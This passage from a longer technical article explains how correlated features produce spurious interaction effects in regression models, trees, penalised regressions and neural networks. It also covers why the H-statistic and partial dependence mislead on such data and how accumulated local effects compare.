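The procedure thus multiplies the true coefficient by the share of the product's variance that curves cannot reproduce. For normal features with a correlation of 0.45, that share is 0.44, close to the simulated value of 0.45. The t-value is also smaller than in a regression that includes the curves and the product together, by a factor equal to the square root of the share.

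For the parents' schooling, Ganzach's published correlations imply that the linear and squared terms reproduce about 83% of the variance of the product. The two-step procedure would therefore shrink a real interaction of −0.012 to about −0.002, and its t-value from −3.80 to about −1.6. Matuschek and Kliegl found −0.00198 and −1.53. They say that the interaction vanishes once the main effects are flexible, but a real interaction of the size Ganzach estimated would have given the same result. To be significant in the second step, it would have needed a t-value of nearly 5 in the regression with squares.

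The third analysis is therefore not evidence against Ganzach's interaction. It is not evidence for the interaction either, because the squares described the curves poorly. Matuschek and Kliegl say that their test detects an ambiguity and cannot prove an interaction spurious. The second step would be more informative if the analyst also fitted smooth curves to the product and regressed the residuals of the outcome on the residuals of the product. The coefficient would then return to its full size, with a standard error that reflects how little independent information the product contains.

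Interactions that remain significant after the two steps are easier to interpret. Matuschek and Kliegl reanalysed 13,523 eye fixations from 48 readers of Uighur, a language that often attaches several suffixes to a word. With linear main effects, two interactions helped to predict where in a word the eye lands. The coefficient for the interaction between word length and the length of the eye's jump into the word shrank only from −40.6 to −35.0 in the second step (t = −7.93), so curved main effects cannot account for it. The coefficient for the interaction between word length and suffix length shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 (t = 0.38). These two features have a correlation of about 0.7, and for normally distributed features with that correlation, a genuine coefficient of 0.14 would shrink to about 0.016. The second result therefore again doesn't show whether the interaction is genuine.

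### Simonsohn's simulations and the replies

Simonsohn revived the subject with *Interacting With Curves*. He simulated 300 scenarios in which two features have curved effects but do not interact, varying the sample size, distributions and curve shapes. He compared the usual linear model with generalised additive models (GAMs), which estimate smooth curves and can add a smooth interaction surface. In his Data Colada post, he calls the linear model's false-positive record "awful" and that of GAMs "great", but gives no rates for either. According to the paper's abstract, linear methods can have false-positive rates of up to 100%, as mentioned earlier, and can reliably produce estimated effects of the wrong sign.

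He recommends GAM simple slopes, a tool that fits a GAM with an interaction surface and then shows how the effect of $x$ changes with $z$. An analyst can run it with one line of code. The results look like those of a conventional analysis, which usually reports the effect of one feature at low and high values of the other.

The post criticized the binning estimator, a method popular in political science. Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019) proposed it in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates from Multiplicative Interaction Models?*, which re-examined 46 published interactions and found that the usual model's assumptions often fail. One of these assumptions is that the effect of $x$ changes at a constant rate with $z$. The binning estimator splits the sample into low, medium and high values of $z$ and fits a separate regression with a product term in each bin. The effect of $x$ can then change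 unevenly with $z$, but the model still assumes that $x$ has a linear effect within each bin. In several of Simonsohn's scenarios, the estimator had a false-positive rate above 70%. He reports that even when all effects are linear, its confidence intervals are about 10% wider than those of a GAM.

Binning is also sensitive to curved effects of other variables. Simulations in *Consequences of Model Misspecification for the Estimation of Nonlinear Interaction Effects* show that when the analyst omits relevant squares of control variables, a test based on binning classifies linear interactions as nonlinear, an error that plots do not reveal.

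In their reply of February 2025, Hainmueller and colleagues grant that Simonsohn usefully drew attention to curved effects, but they say he compared their methods with the wrong benchmark. Their target is the conditional marginal effect, whereas they infer from his code that he estimated the slope at $x = 0$ for each value of $z$. For the disputed example, with the outcome $x^2 - 0.5x$ and a correlation of 0.5, the targets have the following values.

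| Quantity | How it changes with $z$ |
|---|---|
| Average slope of $x$ among cases with a given $z$ | $z - 0.5$ |
| Slope of $x$ at $x = 0$ | $-0.5$ for every $z$ |
| Slope of $x$ in the linear model with a product | $0.8z - 0.5$ |

A test of additivity has to compare slopes at the same value of $x$, despite Hainmueller and colleagues' objection that applied researchers rarely want the effect at a single value. The comparison also has to cover the range of $x$, because the slope can be the same for every $z$ at one value of $x$ and still depend on $z$ elsewhere. For the outcome $x^2z$, the slope with respect to $x$ is zero at $x = 0$ whatever $z$ is, but it changes with $z$ at every other value of $x$.

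Serrano-Serrat summarizes this comparison for two groups in a single number, the average interactive partial effect. It is the difference between the groups' slopes at each value of $x$, averaged over everyone's values of $x$. His other quantity, the difference between the groups' average marginal effects, uses each group's own values of $x$ instead. In one of his simulated examples, the true difference in average marginal effects is −0.42 and the average interactive partial effect is 0.70, while the interaction in a linear model of the data is not significant. An analyst could report a negative interaction, a positive one or none, depending on the quantity and the model. An average interactive partial effect of zero would not establish additivity, since differences in slope can cancel over the range of $x$.

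Another of his simulations shows a problem with methods that assume straight lines. In one group, the outcome falls with a slope of −1 over the lower three quarters of the values of $x$ and rises with a slope of 1 over the top quarter. In the other group, $x$ has no effect. The distribution of $x$ is skewed and identical in both groups, so both quantities equal −0.5. But across 1,000 samples of 2,000 observations, the linear model's interaction coefficient was positive on average. Least squares gives extra weight to values far from the centre, and in a skewed distribution these lie mostly in the long upper tail, where the outcome rises.

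The kernel estimator that Hainmueller and colleagues defend lets the effect of $x$ vary freely with $z$ but fits a straight line in $x$ at each value of $z$. This works in the disputed example because the least-squares slope equals the average slope for normal features. Serrano-Serrat's simulation suggests that it can fail with skewed features, since his linear model also fits a separate straight line for each group. The reply also recommends double machine learning and related methods, which model the distribution of $x$ as well as the outcome and can tolerate some error in one of the two models. It describes GAMs as useful for exploration but poorly suited to estimating marginal effects.

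GAMs do better in Serrano-Serrat's own simulations, where they estimate both quantities with almost no bias, even when the true relationship has a sharp kink. He warns that their confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the usual calculation treats the chosen degree of smoothness as if it were known in advance. He recommends resampling the data many times and refitting the whole model each time, including its smoothness.

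### How far data can settle the question

Matuschek and Kliegl claim that only experimental control can resolve the ambiguity. This is true for exact dependence, but not in principle for near dependence. Their own simulations suggest this too. Splines avoided the false interaction in simulation 7, where the dependence was nonlinear, and the same procedure detected the true interaction in simulation 4. A fixed list of squares and other powers can fail under nonlinear dependence because it may not include the curve that the product imitates.

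With limited data, their pessimism is often justified. One example has normal features with variance 1, noise with variance 1 and a true product coefficient of 0.1. If the features are uncorrelated, an analyst who allows for a curve in each one needs about 800 observations for an 80% chance of a significant result. The number rises to about 1,700 at a correlation of 0.5, 39,000 at 0.9 and 3.9 million at 0.99. Few studies in psychology or political science could meet the last two requirements.

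Researchers who cannot assign the features can still choose which cases to collect. A survey of parents' schooling could include more families in which one parent has far more schooling than the other. A product and a pair of curves differ most for these families, so the sample would give a more precise answer than a random one of the same size. Selecting families by these two features alone does not change the regression function, because the average expectation for each combination stays the same. No sampling plan can supply combinations that do not exist. For example, a Uighur word cannot be shorter than its own suffixes, so a model's prediction for such a word would depend entirely on the shape of the fitted function.

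## How trees, penalised regressions and neural networks learn interactions they do not need

The false interactions in the previous sections arose because the analyst's model had no suitable term for a curve. Flexible learning algorithms largely avoid this problem because they can fit a curve without knowing its shape in advance. But Friedman and Popescu point out that these algorithms can still learn false interactions when features are correlated. If the outcome follows a curve in one feature, a model can approximate the curve with that feature alone or with interactions that involve its close correlates. Both versions can predict very accurately, but the second contains interactions, possibly strong ones, that are not in the regression function.

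When the target depends on $x^2$ and a feature $z$ nearly copies $x$, a decision tree, a penalised regression and a neural network can each learn an interaction between $x$ and $z$ that they do not need.

### A tree that splits on a copy

A decision tree repeatedly splits a group of cases in two at some value of one feature. The algorithm picks the feature and value that most reduce the squared prediction error, and the tree predicts the average outcome in each final group, or leaf. Suppose that $x$ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, that the outcome is $x^2$, and that $z$ always equals $x$. The best first split separates 3 from the lower values, and the second separates 1 from 2. Either feature can be used for either split, because they are identical in the data. The table compares a tree that uses $x$ twice with one that uses $x$ first and $z$ second.

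| | $x$ twice: $z=1$ | $z=2$ | $z=3$ | $x$, then $z$: $z=1$ | $z=2$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $x=2$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $x=3$ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The trees make the same predictions wherever $x$ equals $z$, which is true of every data point. They differ elsewhere, and only the second tree contains an interaction. Raising $z$ from 1 to 3 adds 3 to its prediction when $x$ is 1 and nothing when $x$ is 3.

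Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, weakens this interaction without removing it. If each split falls on $x$ or $z$ with equal probability, half of the trees use both features. Among these, the trees that split on $x$ first and those that split on $z$ first have interactions of the same sign, so averaging does not cancel them. In the average of all four kinds of tree, raising $z$ from 1 to 3 adds 4.75 to the prediction when $x$ is 1 and 3.25 when $x$ is 3.

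An imperfect copy can also end up in the tree. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where $x$ is 1 or 2, $z$ has the other of these two values. Splitting these cases on $z$ then achieves 96% of the error reduction from splitting them on $x$. With plenty of data the algorithm would split on $x$, but branches deep in a tree often contain few cases. In a branch of 20, the two features agree on every case with a probability of 82%, and the two splits then reduce the error equally. A random forest may also split on $z$ because it considers only a random subset of the features at each split, which may include $z$ but not $x$.

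### A penalty that spreads a curve over three terms

Ridge regression chooses its coefficients by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty on their squares:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

Suppose that an analyst offers it $x^2$, $z^2$ and $xz$ when the outcome is $x^2$. If $z$ equals $x$, the three terms are identical in the data and only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions. A coefficient of 1 on $x^2$ has a penalty of $\lambda$, while one third on each term has a penalty of $3\lambda/9$, which is three times smaller. With a small $\lambda$, ridge regression therefore returns approximately

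$$\tfrac13x^2+\tfrac13z^2+\tfrac13xz.$$

The result contains an interaction even though the correct term was available and would have fitted perfectly. When $z$ is only a near-copy, the coefficients depend on the strength of the penalty. The next table gives their large-sample values for normal features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | $x^2$ | $z^2$ | $xz$ |
|---|---|---|---|
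| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | −0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without a penalty, a fit to enough data recovers the true function. A very weak penalty already gives the product a coefficient close to one third, while the two squares share the rest equally only under a much stronger penalty. The product is affected first because $xz$ is almost exactly the average of $x^2$ and $z^2$, and the data distinguish it from that average much less well than they distinguish one square from the other. At a penalty of 0.01, the fitted function fails to explain only 0.04% of the variance of $x^2$, so an ordinary check of predictive accuracy would not reveal that the coefficients are wrong.

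The lasso instead penalises the absolute values of the coefficients. If the three terms are identical, all sets of positive coefficients with the same sum give the same curve and the same penalty. The lasso then has no unique solution, and whether the product enters the model depends on the details of the computation.

### A network unit that averages its inputs

A neural network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to it. Consider a unit that squares the average of $x$ and $z$:

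$$\left(\frac{x+z}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac14x^2+\tfrac14z^2+\tfrac12xz.$$

Suppose a neural network unit computes $(ax_1 + bx_2)^2$, with weights that satisfy $a + b = 1$. When both features equal $x$, the output is $x^2$ for any such weights, but the expanded square contains the product $x_1x_2$ with coefficient $2ab$. This coefficient is zero if the unit ignores one of the features and reaches its maximum of one half at equal weights. Equal weights also minimise $a^2+b^2$, so weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, leads to the largest interaction.

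Training can have a similar effect without any penalty. If $x$ and $z$ are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference $d$ stays at its random starting value. Once the weights sum to 1, the product coefficient is $(1-d^2)/2$. This coefficient is 0.48 for a starting difference of 0.2 and 0.32 for a difference of 0.6, so the random seed alone changes the strength of the interaction.

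For near-copies, the equal weights fit the data less well as the correlation falls. With normal features, the squared average reproduces 99% of the variance of $x^2$ at a correlation of 0.99, but only 90% at a correlation of 0.9. An error of 10% is large enough for further training to correct. This may help explain why the networks in Gao and Sun's experiment, where the copies had a correlation of 0.9, usually showed no proxy interactions while XGBoost did.

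Most networks use units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Di Cecco points out in *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) that the mixed derivative of such a network is zero almost everywhere, because its interactions occur at the kinks. A difference of differences still detects them. For example, the function $\max(0,\,x+z-1)$ is 0 at three corners of the unit square and 1 at the fourth, so its difference of differences is 1.

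### What decides between equivalent models

In these examples the data determine the predictions where $x$ and $z$ are close, but barely constrain how the model divides the curve between the two. The order of the splits, the penalty or the starting weights determine that division. Researchers call a set of models that predict almost equally well a Rashomon set. According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less, although only a small fraction of them predict well.

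Much of the evidence on how explanations change between refits concerns the importance of single features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets in *The Attribution Impossibility* and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of them. Two interchangeable features can swap places in up to half of all retrainings. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces part of the problem to boosting, which fits each tree to the errors left by earlier trees. An arbitrary early choice between correlated features therefore affects all later trees, and changing the seed, learning rate or tree depth can reorder the features with little effect on accuracy. Penalised regression has the same weakness. In *TangledFeatures* (2025), rankings from an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, fluctuated strongly across resampled data when predictors were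 correlated.

This instability can also change which features a real interaction is attributed to. If $x$ interacts with a third feature $w$ and $z$ nearly copies $x$, one refit may show an interaction between $x$ and $w$ and the next an interaction between $z$ and $w$. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1%. Averaging makes a ranking more reproducible, but a reproducible interaction can still be spurious, like the one that remained in the averaged trees above.

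Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measured interactions in networks that predict reoffending from the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida. They searched for networks whose loss was at most 0.05 above that of a reference network. Their interaction score for two features is the increase in loss from replacing both with random values, minus the sum of the increases from replacing each alone. Across the models they found, the score for age and race ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0021. The score also changed sign for each of the other four pairs they list in the same comparison.

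Those models came from a search that rescaled the inputs of the reference network as far as the loss limit allowed. When Li and colleagues varied only the random seed, the ranges were about 85 to 200 times narrower. Good models with different interactions therefore exist, but ordinary retraining on these data produced only a small part of their range. The score is also an imperfect measure of interaction when features are correlated. If the loss is squared error and each replacement value is drawn independently, a perfect additive model of $x+z$ has a score of $2r$ for features with variance 1 and correlation $r$.

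Di Cecco's experiments show how much interaction a network can lose without becoming much less accurate. His measure takes two cases, swaps the value of one feature between them and computes the difference of differences over the four resulting inputs. Adding the average square of this quantity to the training loss pushes a network towards additivity. On California house prices, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the mean squared error on test data rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of it raised the error to 0.470, so some of the interaction was useful. On a small wine dataset, moderate penalties improved accuracy in all ten runs, which suggests that those interactions were mostly overfitting.

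An interaction's initial size was a poor predictor of whether the network would keep it. Di Cecco trained networks on four datasets with five seeds each, and measured every feature's interactions before the penalty took effect and again at the end of training. The rank correlation between the two measurements ranged from −0.26 to 0.81 across runs, with an average of 0.25. In one run on the California data, latitude and longitude began with the largest interactions, which shrank by more than 99.9%, while average occupancy began with the smallest and ended with the largest.

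Dependence between latitude and longitude may explain part of that result. Swapping latitudes between a house in San Diego and one in Eureka, in the far north-west of the state, produces one location in Nevada and another in the Pacific. A network's predictions there can change without affecting its accuracy on Californian houses. But the experiment does not separate this explanation from others, such as interactions that come from noise. None of these studies compares interaction rankings across refits at several levels of feature correlation, which would be the most direct test.

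### An incentive for repeated splits

To discourage spurious interactions, Friedman and Popescu change how they grow the trees from which they build their model. Each node of a tree yields a rule that combines the conditions on the path to that node, such as "$x$ is at most 2 and $z$ is above 1". The final model is a weighted sum of rules and linear terms, with weights from a lasso regression. An interaction can enter the model only through a rule that involves at least two features, so they make such rules less likely to form as each tree grows.

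At each node, the algorithm estimates the improvement $Z_j$ from the best split on every feature $j$. Normally it would split on the feature with the largest improvement. With the incentive, it chooses

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\ \kappa_j Z_j,$$

where $\kappa_j$ is 1 for a feature that has not yet appeared on the path to the node and a fixed number $\kappa>1$ for a feature that has. The first split is unaffected. After that, a new feature must improve the predictions by more than $\kappa$ times as much as one already on the path.

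In the earlier tree example, any $\kappa$ above 1 breaks the tie at the second split in favour of the feature used at the first. Only the trees that use $x$ twice or $z$ twice remain, and an equal mixture of them predicts $(x^2+z^2)/2$. This is additive, so the false interaction is gone, but half of the effect is still attributed to a feature that is not part of the process. Friedman and Popescu note that, even with their incentive, correlated features can still appear in different trees or in separate branches of the same tree.

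They recommend the largest $\kappa$ that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data or in cross-validation. A larger value could suppress real interactions. Suppose a tree has just split on $x$. A split on $w$ would now reduce the error by 10, because the two features truly interact, while another split on $x$ would reduce it by 8. With $\kappa = 1.3$, the second split on $x$ counts as 10.4, so the tree splits on $x$ again. If $w$ is unrelated to $x$ and the interaction is strong, losing the interaction will reduce accuracy, and the analyst will know to lower $\kappa$.

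Removing a real interaction reduces accuracy much less when the features are correlated. The earlier calculation showed that, at a correlation of 0.9, two parabolas reproduce 98.9% of the variance of a product, so a model can lose the interaction with hardly any effect on its predictions. The recommended $\kappa$ could then remove real interactions as well as false ones, and the absence of an interaction from the final model would be weak evidence that the features do not interact.

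The incentive is also less effective for dependence other than collinearity, as Friedman and Popescu acknowledge. Suppose a tree has already split on $x$ and reaches a branch where $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, with outcomes of 4, 0 and 4. If $z = x^2$, one split on $z$ separates the zero from the fours and removes all the error. The best single split on $x$ removes only a quarter of it, so $\kappa$ would have to exceed 4 to prevent the mixed rule. A value that high would also block many real interactions. Friedman and Popescu report no value of $\kappa$ for their two illustrations, and the features in their artificial example are independent, so that example could not test the incentive.

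The method works only for trees because only a tree has a distinct step at which a second feature joins the first. Ridge regression fits all its coefficients at once, and a network unit usually gives some weight to every input from the start. To favour main effects in networks, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, instead added a small separate network for each feature and penalised the main network's weights, so that the small networks would fit the curved effects of single features.

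Tsang and colleagues tested this on ten known functions and ranked all pairs of features by interaction strength. They scored each ranking by the probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On one function with separate main effects, the extra networks raised the score from 0.85 to 0.996. On another, which contained $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, the extra networks lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.70, because three separate parabolas can approximate this interaction. The features were uniformly distributed and not deliberately correlated. Strong correlation would make it even easier for separate curves to approximate a real interaction.

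### Rules that combine several features

The R package pre implements Friedman and Popescu's approach to fitting sets of rules. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) warns that a rule that mentions two features may look like an interaction but reflect only the main effects of correlated features. If $x$ and $z$ are nearly equal, the rule "$x$ is positive and $z$ is positive" selects almost the same cases as "$x$ is positive".

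Other rules may also cancel the interaction. Adding the rule "$x$ is positive and $z$ is not" with the same weight leaves only the effect of $x$ being positive, so the fitted model as a whole has no interaction between the features, even though both rules mention $z$. If the features are correlated and no rule cancels the interaction, the fitted model has an interaction that the regression function may lack.

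Before the lasso step, the package by default removes any rule that is perfectly collinear with an earlier one in the training data. If "$x$ is at most 2 and $x$ is above 1" and "$x$ is at most 2 and $z$ is above 1" select the same cases, only the rule from the earlier tree remains. The analyst may therefore see a main effect or an interaction depending on which tree the program grew first.

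## False interactions from predictions at unrealistic inputs

Equally accurate models can disagree at inputs where two nearly identical features take very different values. Whether an analyst reports a false interaction therefore depends partly on where the detection method evaluates the model. The H-statistic, a popular method, relies on predictions for combinations of feature values that may never occur.

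### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

To compute a model's partial dependence on a feature, an analyst sets that feature to a given value in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions. The same recipe works for a set $s$ of several features:

$$\hat F_s(x_s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N F\left(x_s,\,x_{i\setminus s}\right).$$

Here $x_{i\setminus s}$ stands for row $i$'s values of all the other features. Friedman and Popescu compare the joint partial dependence on two features, $x$ and $z$, with the two separate ones, after shifting each to a mean of zero:

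$$H^2=\frac{\sum_i\left[\hat F_{xz}(x_i,z_i)-\hat F_x(x_i)-\hat F_z(z_i)\right]^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{xz}(x_i,z_i)^2}.$$

The numerator of $H^2$ measures what remains of the joint partial dependence after subtracting the separate ones, and the denominator measures the joint partial dependence's total variation. $H^2$ is interpreted as the fraction of variance that the separate effects do not capture. Many studies report the square root, $H$. An $H$ of 0.2 corresponds to an $H^2$ of 0.04.

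### Mixing one row with another

Kronseder's *PDP and Correlated Features* gives the example of a model that predicts potato size from the amounts of soil and water. The prediction is the sum of the two amounts if they are in proportion, and zero otherwise, because the plant dies. All the farmers in the data know how to grow potatoes, so the amounts are in proportion in every observation. The following table shows a simplified version with three farms, whose predictions are in bold.

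| | Water 1 | Water 2 | Water 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil 1 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Soil 2 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| Soil 3 | 0 | 0 | **6** |

To find the partial dependence on soil at a value of 3, the analyst combines the third farm's soil with each farm's water and averages the predictions, which are 0, 0 and 6. Two of these three combinations describe farms that do not exist. Across the whole table, the calculation uses nine combinations, six of which never occur.

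The partial dependences on soil and water each rise from 2/3 to 4/3 to 2. Together they account for only two thirds of the rise from 2 to 6 in the actual predictions, which gives an $H^2$ of 0.11. Yet soil plus water gives the right prediction for every farm, so the model is additive on the support and the false interaction comes entirely from the zeros. In Kronseder's own version, with 100 observations, the partial dependence curves are mostly straight until about half of the maximum amount and then bend, although the data contain no such bend.

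The mixed inputs become less realistic as the dependence gets stronger. For normal features with equal variances, the gap between $x$ and $z$ is more than three times its standard deviation in only 0.3% of observations. When one row's $x$ is combined with another row's $z$, the gap exceeds that same threshold in 3% of inputs at a correlation of 0.5, 34% at 0.9 and 76% at 0.99.

But unrealistic inputs alone do not produce a false $H^2$. If a model has no interaction between $x$ and $z$, it is the sum of a part that omits $x$ and a part that omits $z$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the joint partial dependence equals the two separate ones plus a constant, which the centring removes. $H^2$ is then zero, however strongly the features depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove that, for linear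 models fitted by least squares, the partial dependence on each feature is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, whatever the correlations.

A false value therefore requires a model that is not additive, but the model can depart from additivity only where data are scarce. For example, the two small decision trees in the previous section made identical predictions at every data point, but the tree that split twice on $x$ has an $H^2$ of 0, and the tree that split on $x$ and then on its copy $z$ has an $H^2$ of 0.02.

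### Nearly the same predictions, opposite scores

The contrast can be much larger. Let $x$ and $z$ be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, and compare the models $x^2$ and $xz$. Their predictions have a correlation of

$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}}=0.995,$$

so they are nearly interchangeable for prediction. The model $x^2$ is additive and has an $H^2$ of 0. For $xz$, the partial dependence on $x$ is $x$ times the average of $z$, which is zero, and the partial dependence on $z$ is zero for the same reason. Subtracting them removes nothing from the joint partial dependence, so $H^2$ is 1.

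The two features have opposite signs in only 4.5% of observations, but in half of the mixed inputs. Where the signs differ, $xz$ is negative, and these negative predictions cancel the positive ones and flatten both partial dependence curves. Averaging the predictions only over observations with a given $x$ would produce a curve that is almost exactly $x^2$.

Other models that fit about as well can have almost any score. The table includes the approximate result of the ridge regression and the squared average from the previous section.

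| Model | Correlation of its predictions with $x^2$ | $H^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(x^2+z^2+xz)/3$ | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| $\left(\frac{x+z}{2}\right)^2$ | 0.995 | 0.25 |
| $xz$ | 0.995 | 1 |
| $2xz-x^2$ | 0.98 | 3.96 |

The last row shows that $H^2$ is not a true share of variance when features are dependent, because it can exceed 1.

The denominator causes another problem. Gao and Sun point out that $H^2$ measures the shape of a joint effect but not its size. If a table contains only an interaction, its $H^2$ is 1, and multiplying every entry by a millionth doesn't change that. A pair of irrelevant features can therefore score higher than a pair with a real interaction and large main effects. Friedman and Popescu's artificial example has 92 irrelevant features, which form 4,186 pairs.

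Gao and Sun propose ranking pairs by the size of the interaction, without dividing by anything. They prove that this ranking puts every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair if the error in each estimated joint effect is less than half the size of the weakest true interaction. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. Both changes remove tiny false interactions from the top of the list, but neither helps when a model has learned $xz$ in place of $x^2$, because the false interaction is then as large as the model's whole output.

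### Experiments with empty regions

Sorokina and colleagues tested the statistic with RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's program for building models from rules. They drew two features uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the additive outcome $x_1^3+x_2^3$. They made a second dataset by removing the points where both features were positive. The estimated interaction rose from 0.0243 to 0.0824, although neither dataset contains an interaction.

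An empty quadrant can have this effect in a tree. Suppose the first split separates positive from negative values of $x_1$. The branch with positive $x_1$ contains only negative values of $x_2$, so the tree cannot split there on a positive value of $x_2$, and raising $x_2$ from 0 to 10 leaves the prediction unchanged. In the other branch, the same change raises the true outcome by 1,000, and the tree can learn this from the data. The missing observations therefore create an interaction in the tree.

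Removing the quadrant gives the features a correlation of only −0.36, and about one in nine mixed inputs falls in the empty region. The data can therefore have a large gap even when the correlation is moderate. However, Sorokina and colleagues report only one estimate for each dataset and do not give the sample size. The second dataset has about a quarter fewer points, which may account for part of the increase. Even the full dataset has a score above zero, so an analyst needs to know what score to expect without an interaction, which a later section discusses.

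Hooker and Mentch studied the same kind of extrapolation with different measures. They simulated ten features, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome that depended linearly on them, with very little noise. Two of the features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the others were independent. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, neural networks and linear models to 2,000 observations and repeated this 50 times. They then measured each feature's importance by how much the error grew when they shuffled its values among the rows, which creates the same mixed inputs as partial dependence.

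With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly by importance. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still gave the correct order, but the forests and networks put $x_1$ and $x_2$ above three other features that also had a coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In a variant with weaker effects for $x_1$ and $x_2$, larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak, but the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 observations when the correlation was strong.

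In a simpler simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 forests on 200 points each. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ had no effect, and the features again had a correlation of 0.9. The forests' predictions depended only on $x_1$ where there was data, but they also depended on $x_2$ in the empty corners, because each tree used an average from whichever end of the data its splits happened to reach. When neural networks were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions differed more from one network to another the farther the inputs were from the observations.

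These results show that flexible models are unreliable at mixed inputs, but Hooker and Mentch did not measure interactions, and unreliable predictions do not always produce a false interaction. Suppose a forest correctly predicts 0 where both features are 0 and 1 where both are 1, which are the two corners with data, and predicts 0.5 at each empty corner. The difference of differences is $1-0.5-0.5+0=0$, so the forest has a false main effect of $x_2$ but no interaction. A false interaction appears only if the errors at the two empty corners do not cancel.

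Accuracy on the available data does not reveal the problem. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) fitted two random forests to 2,000 simulated observations of two features with a correlation of −0.9. One forest was limited to a single randomly chosen feature at each split, and the other could use either feature. Both explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. On a regular grid that also covered the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, while a correctly specified linear model had an error of 0.04.

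### Recent studies that use the statistic

Researchers still use $H$ with dependent features, sometimes with a warning. Rodríguez and Plunk (2026), in *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database*, apply it to more than 800,000 designs for stellarators, fusion devices that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. They caution that the statistic can mislead when features are very strongly correlated. They started from a regular grid of input values, which would make the inputs independent, but kept only the combinations with a valid solution. Discarding the others can leave holes in the support, like the missing quadrant in Sorokina and colleagues' experiment.

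*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports $H$ for all six pairs of inputs to a neural network that predicts how much light snow reflects. The values range from 0.04 to 0.18, and the study concludes that the network is mostly additive. It also reports that the values remain stable when the calculation accounts for correlations between the features. This check is useful because a false interaction from unrealistic inputs would probably change. Low values are still weak evidence about snow itself, since a network can represent a real interaction between correlated features with a separate curve for each feature.

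Another 2026 study, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, divides the data into regions so that a separate additive model can describe each one. It chooses the regions by measuring how much a feature's effect on the predictions varies between cases, which again requires mixed inputs. The study acknowledges the bias from extrapolation but argues that real interactions will still produce a high score. That argument addresses the risk of missing a real interaction, but the method could still divide the data because of a false one.

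### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative that avoids distant inputs. Partial dependence on $x$ moves every case to the same value of $x$, however far away it is. ALE takes only the cases that already have a value close to $t$, measures how their predictions respond to a small change in $x$, and averages these responses. It then adds up the average responses from the lowest value of $x$ to the value of interest:

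$$f_{x}(x)=\int_{x_0}^{x}E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(t,Z)\,\middle|\,X=t\right]dt-\text{constant}.$$

In practice, the software divides the range of $x$ into intervals and moves each case only to the two ends of its own interval.

The second-order effect for a pair of features starts from the mixed derivative, averages it over cases with similar values of both features, and accumulates it in both directions. Apley then subtracts the main effects of the result, so that the second-order effect contains only interaction. If the model has just two features, his decomposition implies that this equals

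$$f_{xz}(x,z)=f(x,z)-f_x(x)-f_z(z)-E[f].$$

This has the same structure as the numerator of $H^2$, but with ALE main effects instead of partial dependences. In a potato model with many farms whose proportions vary slightly, small changes in soil or water would mostly keep a farm within the range where the plant survives. Both main effects would then be straight lines with slope 1, and almost no interaction would remain.

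For the model $xz$ with standard normal features, the response to a small change in $x$ is $z$. Its average among cases with $x=t$ is $rt$, so the main effect of $x$ is $rx^2/2$ plus a constant. The main effect of $z$ has the same form, which leaves

$$f_{xz}(x,z)=xz-\frac r2\left(x^2+z^2\right),$$

with variance $(1-r^2)^2$. The next table divides this by the variance of the model's predictions, $1+r^2$.

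| Correlation | $H^2$ of $xz$ | Second-order ALE as a share of the variance of $xz$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0002 |

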